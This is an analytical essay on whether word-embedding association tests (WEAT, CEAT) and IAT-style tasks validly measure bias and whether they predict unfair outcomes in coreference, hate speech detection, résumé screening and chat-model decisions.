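In *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure* (2021), Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham accept that direct and indirect measures may reflect the same underlying attitude, and say that many theories of automatic thought allow for this. An attitude can operate automatically even if the person who holds it could report it. Schimmack replies that researchers could then use cheaper questionnaires instead. He adds that a meta-analysis cited in the IAT's defence implies that even a perfectly reliable IAT would explain only about 2% of behaviour beyond what self-reports explain. Vianello and Bar-Anan call the validation incomplete but still regard the IAT as the best candidate for measuring a person's automatic judgements. None of these arguments establishes that the IAT detects attitudes that people don't know they hold.

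The dispute continues. In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), Axt, Connor and colleagues, a team including co-authors of both the 2009 and the 2013 meta-analyses, jointly tested how indirect measures relate to discrimination by white Americans. Schimmack had already objected to what seems to be an earlier version in *Willful Incompetence* (2025), a post on his blog, Replication Index. He describes the article as finding that the IAT predicts behaviour, such as trusting a partner with money, and is distinct from self-report. He replies that similar tasks can produce the same pattern simply because they share features.

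### Which doubts carry over to WEAT

The case for saying that embeddings contain human implicit biases runs roughly as follows:

1. On average, people sort some pairings of words faster than others.
2. Embeddings associate the same words in the same direction.
3. The average difference in speed reflects implicit bias.
4. Therefore embeddings contain the implicit biases of human beings.

The IAT's modest reliability hardly affects the first premise, because random errors in individual scores largely cancel in an average. Its weak correlations with behaviour don't affect the premise either. If everyone had exactly the same bias, the IAT could not predict who discriminates, but the average bias could still be large and real. The weak correlations do undermine the inference from "matches the IAT" to "will discriminate", which readers may draw on their own.

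Schimmack's argument bears on the third premise. If the IAT mostly measures attitudes that people would also report, then embeddings match human attitudes, and the word "implicit" adds nothing. Greenwald and colleagues define "implicit" as "indirectly measured" rather than unconscious, which makes the premise easier to defend but the conclusion much less striking. Schimmack compares falling back on the claim that the IAT measures "associations" to saying that a thermometer measures the expansion of mercury.

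The two tests may also share a flaw. Greenwald and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar category will wrongly appear to be disliked in an IAT, and embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones. The tests could therefore agree partly because unfamiliarity affects both. The problem is probably smaller for the IAT, since experiments suggest that unfamiliar names have little effect on the results as long as people can sort them easily.

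Judging WEAT results by whether they match the IAT creates another problem. Caliskan and Lewis report that a Polish version of the science and gender test gave a result opposite to the stereotype because most of the Polish science words are grammatically feminine. After Autumn Toney and Caliskan removed the direction for grammatical gender from the vectors, the result agreed with the IAT. The correction has a sound linguistic reason, but if researchers look for faults mainly when a score disagrees with the IAT, agreement becomes weaker evidence for either test. This matters because the 2017 paper claimed that its results add to the IAT's credibility. The Turkish result still disagrees with the IAT, and Caliskan and Lewis suggest that poor vectors or the language's lack of gendered pronouns may explain it.

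### Text and average attitudes

Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, ran a better test of the third premise by checking whether text matches IAT scores more closely than it matches what people say. They used about 200,000 completed sessions covering 95 pairs of concepts, such as dogs and cats or gay and straight people. WEAT explained 13% of the variation in average IAT scores across the pairs. Bhatia and Walasek left out WEAT's division by the standard deviation because it obscured how the tests differ in size.

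Their own method did better. They trained a regression to predict human ratings of pleasantness for nearly 14,000 words from the words' vectors, then used it to rate the concepts in each IAT. This method closely resembles the valence projection that Caliskan's group adopted the same year. Its ratings explained 26% of the variation in IAT scores, but no more than 13% of the variation in any of eleven self-report measures. Adding the ratings to people's stated preferences raised the share of IAT variation explained from 24% to 41%.

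This is the strongest evidence that text matches something in IAT averages that self-reports miss. Bhatia and Walasek say it doesn't bear on the IAT as a measure of individuals, so it doesn't refute Schimmack. Their method explained 55% of the variation for IATs that used words but only 12% for those that used pictures. They attribute the gap to the labels they chose for the pictured concepts, and asking people for better words did raise the overall figure to 32%. But part of the match may also arise because both the IAT and the vectors reflect how pleasant the words themselves are, whatever people think of the things they name.

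Of the self-report measures, text best predicted people's beliefs about how their *culture* views the two concepts. Text also predicted IAT scores better where there was more cultural pressure to think a certain way. Both findings fit the proposal by Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017), in *The Bias of Crowds*, that implicit bias is more a property of situations than of people. On their account, surroundings bring certain associations to mind, so individual scores fluctuate while averages for places stay stable. *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* similarly links people's implicit bias to the society around them. Schimmack disputes that situations matter much, citing more than 3,000 medical students whose race IAT scores correlated at 0.40 over six years, no lower than over shorter gaps. That stability might also come from the students' environments staying the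 same.

If Payne and his co-authors are right, the comparison with WEAT makes more sense than it would for a personality test, because text is part of people's surroundings. But biases differ between groups, and Caliskan and Lewis note that white Americans tend to show a pro-white bias on the race IAT, while Black Americans show none or even the opposite. An embedding trained on both groups' writing gives one score for both groups together.

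Comparing language communities avoids part of this problem. Caliskan and Lewis describe a 2020 study in which Lewis and Gary Lupyan ran the career and family test on embeddings for 25 languages. The text in 22 of them associated men with careers and women with home. Speakers of languages with stronger associations also tended to show stronger biases, as measured by more than 650,000 IATs, though the correlation was only moderate.

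These correlations don't show whether language shapes people's associations or reflects them. Studying the language children encounter may help, because they meet these associations while still learning the stereotypes. Lewis and colleagues found stronger gender associations in books for children under six than in comparable amounts of adult fiction, whereas Charlesworth and colleagues found roughly equal levels in language aimed at children and at adults. Caliskan and Lewis propose testing whether changes in text come before changes in IAT scores, or experimentally altering what people read and hear. They doubt that a short laboratory session could expose people to enough language to change their associations.

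## Whether bias in embeddings predicts unfair results in applications

Researchers call bias in the vectors themselves *intrinsic* and bias in an application's results *extrinsic*. WEAT measures intrinsic bias. A hiring program that wrongly rejects more qualified women than qualified men shows extrinsic bias. Anyone who lowers a WEAT score to make software fairer assumes that intrinsic bias leads to extrinsic bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier research that had checked this assumption. They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, and wrote that WEAT had gone from indicating bias to predicting it by a "somewhat muddy logical journey".

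### Turning the bias up and down

They changed the bias in an embedding to see whether an application built on it changed too. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and reduced the bias in two ways. They deleted some stereotyped sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", from the training text, or they moved the finished vectors, pushing "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". They increased the bias by doing the reverse.

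They then built the embeddings into coreference systems, which work out whom a pronoun refers to, and hate speech detectors, training hundreds of models in all. A coreference system counted as biased if it did better when the pronoun fit the stereotype for a job (a male physician) than when it didn't (a female physician). A hate speech detector counted as biased if it worked better on tweets about one group than on tweets about another. For each program, they compared precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds). They tested hate speech detection in Spanish as well as English, with new WEAT word lists for gender and for migrants.

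WEAT scores and application bias had no consistent relationship. In coreference, they had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but not with fastText. In English hate speech detection, WEAT's correlation with the recall gap was positive when the researchers had moved the vectors and negative when they had edited the text, so there was no overall trend. The Spanish results showed no overall positive correlation for either gender or migrants. Even before the researchers altered the vectors or text, the choice of embedding method could reverse the bias. The English detector was 10 points more precise on hate speech aimed at men than on hate speech aimed at women with fastText, but 4 points less precise with word2vec.

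Goldfarb-Tarrant and her co-authors advise against using WEAT to measure bias in models or progress in removing it. They still consider WEAT a good way to describe human texts, which is much of what the 2017 paper used it for.

However, one of their WEAT tests compares maths and arts words, and there is no obvious reason why it should predict mistakes about physicians and secretaries. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) therefore took the WEAT words from the data used to test each application. For coreference, these were the stereotyped jobs in the test sentences and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they were words typical of each group's tweets and words typical of hateful and harmless tweets. The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT and application bias across 45 embeddings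 with different amounts of bias.

| Application | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with the 2017 words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

Matching the words made a large difference for coreference but almost none for hate speech, where only one of the twelve matched correlations was statistically significant. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a coreference system has to link a job to a pronoun, and WEAT measures how close those words are. A hate speech detector classifies whole tweets, and a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

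Even in the coreference experiments, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still produced a performance gap of about 0.1 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, so a score of zero doesn't mean the system is fair. The correlations also come from embeddings in which the researchers had deliberately shifted the job words and their neighbours, and they may be weaker among unaltered embeddings. A developer who has the test data needed to choose matching words could test the application directly instead.

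### What survives further training

Many developers now start from a pretrained contextual model and train it further on their own task. This *fine-tuning* can change the vectors, so a bias score measured beforehand may no longer apply. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether stereotypes from pretraining carry over into the application. Their work casts doubt on a method that Ryan Steed had helped to develop, since he and Caliskan wrote the image version of WEAT in 2021.

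Steed and colleagues found that reducing bias in the pretrained model may not improve its behaviour after fine-tuning, and that choosing the fine-tuning data carefully is more promising. But pretraining still matters, because they also found that simply changing how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data doesn't work on a pretrained model.

Xisen Jin and colleagues had been more optimistic in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They fine-tuned a model on one or more tasks while correcting for bias, replaced its final layer, and fine-tuned it on a new task without further correction. They concluded from experiments on hate speech, toxicity, occupation prediction and coreference that the approach was effective. The disagreement may come partly from when bias is corrected, since Jin's team corrected it while the model was learning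 a task.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested CEAT, the version of WEAT that Guo and Caliskan designed for contextual models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to predict people's occupations from short biographies and, separately, to identify whom pronouns refer to. They trained some versions on data edited to reduce gender bias. Across these versions, CEAT scores explained at most 8% of the variation in any measure of bias in occupation prediction. For the pronoun task, they explained between 0.2% and 36%, depending on the measure.

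In one edit to the data, Orgad and her co-authors discarded surplus biographies so that every occupation had equal numbers of men and women. In the original system, the gap between the sexes in correct predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of women in each occupation. The edit reduced this correlation to 0.32, while the CEAT score stayed at 0.22. When they then retrained only the final layer on the original data, the correlation rose back to 0.70. Most of the improvement had therefore been in that layer, which CEAT does not measure, so its score arguably should not have changed.

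A second edit removed names and words such as "she" and "husband" from the biographies, which made it much harder for a classifier to infer a person's gender from the model's vectors. The vectors had therefore changed, but CEAT rose only from 0.22 to 0.23.

Orgad and her co-authors recommend measuring how easily a classifier can extract gender instead. Their measure explained 82% of the variation in the main coreference gap, against 25% for CEAT, but it never explained more than 35% for occupation prediction before the retraining. They acknowledge that the comparison may favour their measure, because they calculated it on the same data as the application bias but calculated CEAT on unrelated text. Katô and Miyao later found that the same mismatch mattered a lot for coreference.

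### Evidence from Caliskan's group

Caliskan's group has published several studies that bear on this question. The study by Ghate and colleagues does not answer Goldfarb-Tarrant, because the researchers didn't measure whether the models work better for some groups than for others. Its title says that intrinsic bias "correlates with downstream performance", which sounds like a reply to her, but performance here means accuracy on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks.

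They ran 26 association tests on their 131 models, using every combination of pictures and words as targets and attributes. More accurate models had stronger associations of flowers and musical instruments with pleasantness (correlations from 0.44 to 0.82). For gender, the shift towards men in more accurate models appeared in two of the four combinations, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.27. The results for race and age were mostly insignificant. The flower and instrument results probably show only that more accurate models learn common associations better.

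Ghate and colleagues found that the choice of dataset predicted the association scores, while the model's design, its size and the amount of data had no significant effect. Effect sizes were 0.61 higher in models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality than in models trained on a collection whose makers had replaced people's names with the word "person". They suspect that removing the names lowered the scores, but they didn't test this. The findings support the idea that scores reflect the training data, and they give developers a reason to check filters designed to raise accuracy, but they don't show that anyone gets a worse result from the finished product.

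In *Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models*, Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan (2023) came closer to studying an application. They took sentences from a psychological scale of social rejection, such as "It is ___ for me to rent a room to someone who has depression", had six language models fill in the missing word, and had people judge the results. The probability of a negative word was on average 20% higher for the 93 stigmatised conditions, which ranged from facial scars to homelessness, than for 29 others. Bias in the language models correlated at 0.79 with bias in four sentiment classifiers, programs that label text as positive or negative. For example, all four classifiers labelled "They are people who have less than a high school education" as negative.

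This is the highest correlation that Caliskan's group has reported between a language model's bias and an application's, but it doesn't validate WEAT, because the team measured bias from the model's word predictions, not with WEAT. With only four classifiers, the correlation probably reflects which conditions fared badly, so it wouldn't show that a more biased model makes a more biased classifier. Negative labels also aren't necessarily unfair, since a classifier that marks a sentence about lung cancer as negative may be responding to the disease and not to the patient. Whether the labels cause harm would depend on how they are used. For example, a moderation filter could use them to hide posts in which patients describe themselves.

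### When similarity decides the outcome

Kyra Wilson and Caliskan studied résumé screening in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). In retrieval, software turns a job description and each résumé into vectors and ranks the résumés by their similarity to the job. The ranking comes directly from the embeddings, without a separately trained classifier, so swapping the name on a résumé can change the applicant's rank if it changes the similarity score.

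Suppose two résumés differ only in the name, and a retrieval system scores them 0.812 and 0.809. The difference is tiny, but the first résumé always ranks higher, and if the cut-off falls between them, only the first applicant gets an interview. However, in a pool where qualifications spread the scores from 0.6 to 0.9, the same difference would seldom change who gets an interview. WEAT's effect size doesn't distinguish these situations because it ignores the size of the raw differences. Auditors of a retrieval system therefore need to examine the rankings.

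Ghate and colleagues, citing Wilson and Caliskan, warn that models may represent rare names poorly. That would be an artefact in a study using WEAT to measure how a text portrays a group, but it still disadvantages an applicant whose rare name lowers their rank.

The same reasoning applies wherever similarity directly produces the result, including document search and programs that label a photograph by finding the closest caption. Even there, it wouldn't justify using a standard WEAT score to predict results, because the distance between names and pleasant words is a different measurement from the distance between résumés and job descriptions. The reasoning applies much less to chat models, which write out an answer, or to fine-tuned classifiers, which can learn to ignore or exaggerate an association.

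### Associations and decisions in chat models

Because companies often don't let outsiders see the vectors inside their chat models, Bai, Wang and colleagues turned the IAT into a written task in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025). They give the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices, and ask it to put one of the names next to each word. The score is the share of wedding words given to Julia plus the share of office words given to Ben, minus 1. If Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 is the maximum.

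Across eight models, the researchers found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In the example they print, GPT-4, which showed little bias on standard tests, assigned "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. They also asked the models to make decisions, such as which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The models again tended to follow the stereotypes, though less strongly.

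When GPT-4 wrote a word list and then made a decision, each one-point rise in the list's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. Association scores from embeddings predicted the decisions less well, but the embeddings were at a disadvantage because they came from a separate OpenAI model. GPT-4 also did both tasks within a single prompt, so the word list it had just written may have influenced its decisions.

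The decisions were unusual because GPT-4 had to divide two roles between two people with almost no other information. When Bai and her co-authors asked about one person at a time, the bias shrank. GPT-4 then answered yes 91% of the time for women studying science and 100% of the time for women studying humanities.

For some models, the association score also depends on whether they reason before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word task on 15 of the stereotypes with and without reasoning. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13 and its non-reasoning GPT-4.1 scored 0.41, but these are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

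Reasoning didn't reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative connotation of the word "cause". Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values that the companies trained into their models. They add that the models might be less biased or might only score lower on this task. They didn't test the models' decisions.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, gave eight newer models an association test and a decision test, using Chilean surnames that signal social class. In the association test, each model divided 100 points of probability among the kinds of school and university that a person with a given surname might have attended. In the decision test, the models scored 192 invented candidates for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The same candidate appeared with an upper-class surname,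 a common surname and no surname.

| Model | Extra high-status points for upper-class surnames | Effect on decision score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
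| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

All eight models also gave upper-class surnames more high-status points than equally unfamiliar surnames with no class meaning, so rarity doesn't explain the associations. Yet the effects on decisions were close to zero, and for five models the results ruled out a difference of more than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

The correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20 and not significant. With eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and there was hardly any discrimination for the associations to predict. The near-zero effects in the models with the strongest associations are therefore better evidence than the correlation. The study's only author did not run the planned checks with repeated runs and English prompts because the project had exceeded its budget.

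These results don't necessarily contradict Bai's. Abdullah X gave the models relevant evidence about each candidate and asked for a score, while Bai and her co-authors gave them two people and little basis for choosing between them except the stereotype. An association may matter mainly when a model has no better evidence. Removing the explicit scoring weights didn't produce a reliable advantage for upper-class surnames, but the models still had the candidates' qualifications.

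A test that only compares groups with each other would not detect one effect in the surname study. Qwen 3.7 Max scored candidates 2.7 to 5.8 points lower when given a surname of any kind. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, describes a similar pattern. One Gemini model gave an underqualified résumé a lower score when it had either a male or a female name, and one Claude model gave a well-qualified résumé a higher score with either. WEAT subtracts one group's score from the other's, so a penalty applied equally to both would cancel out.
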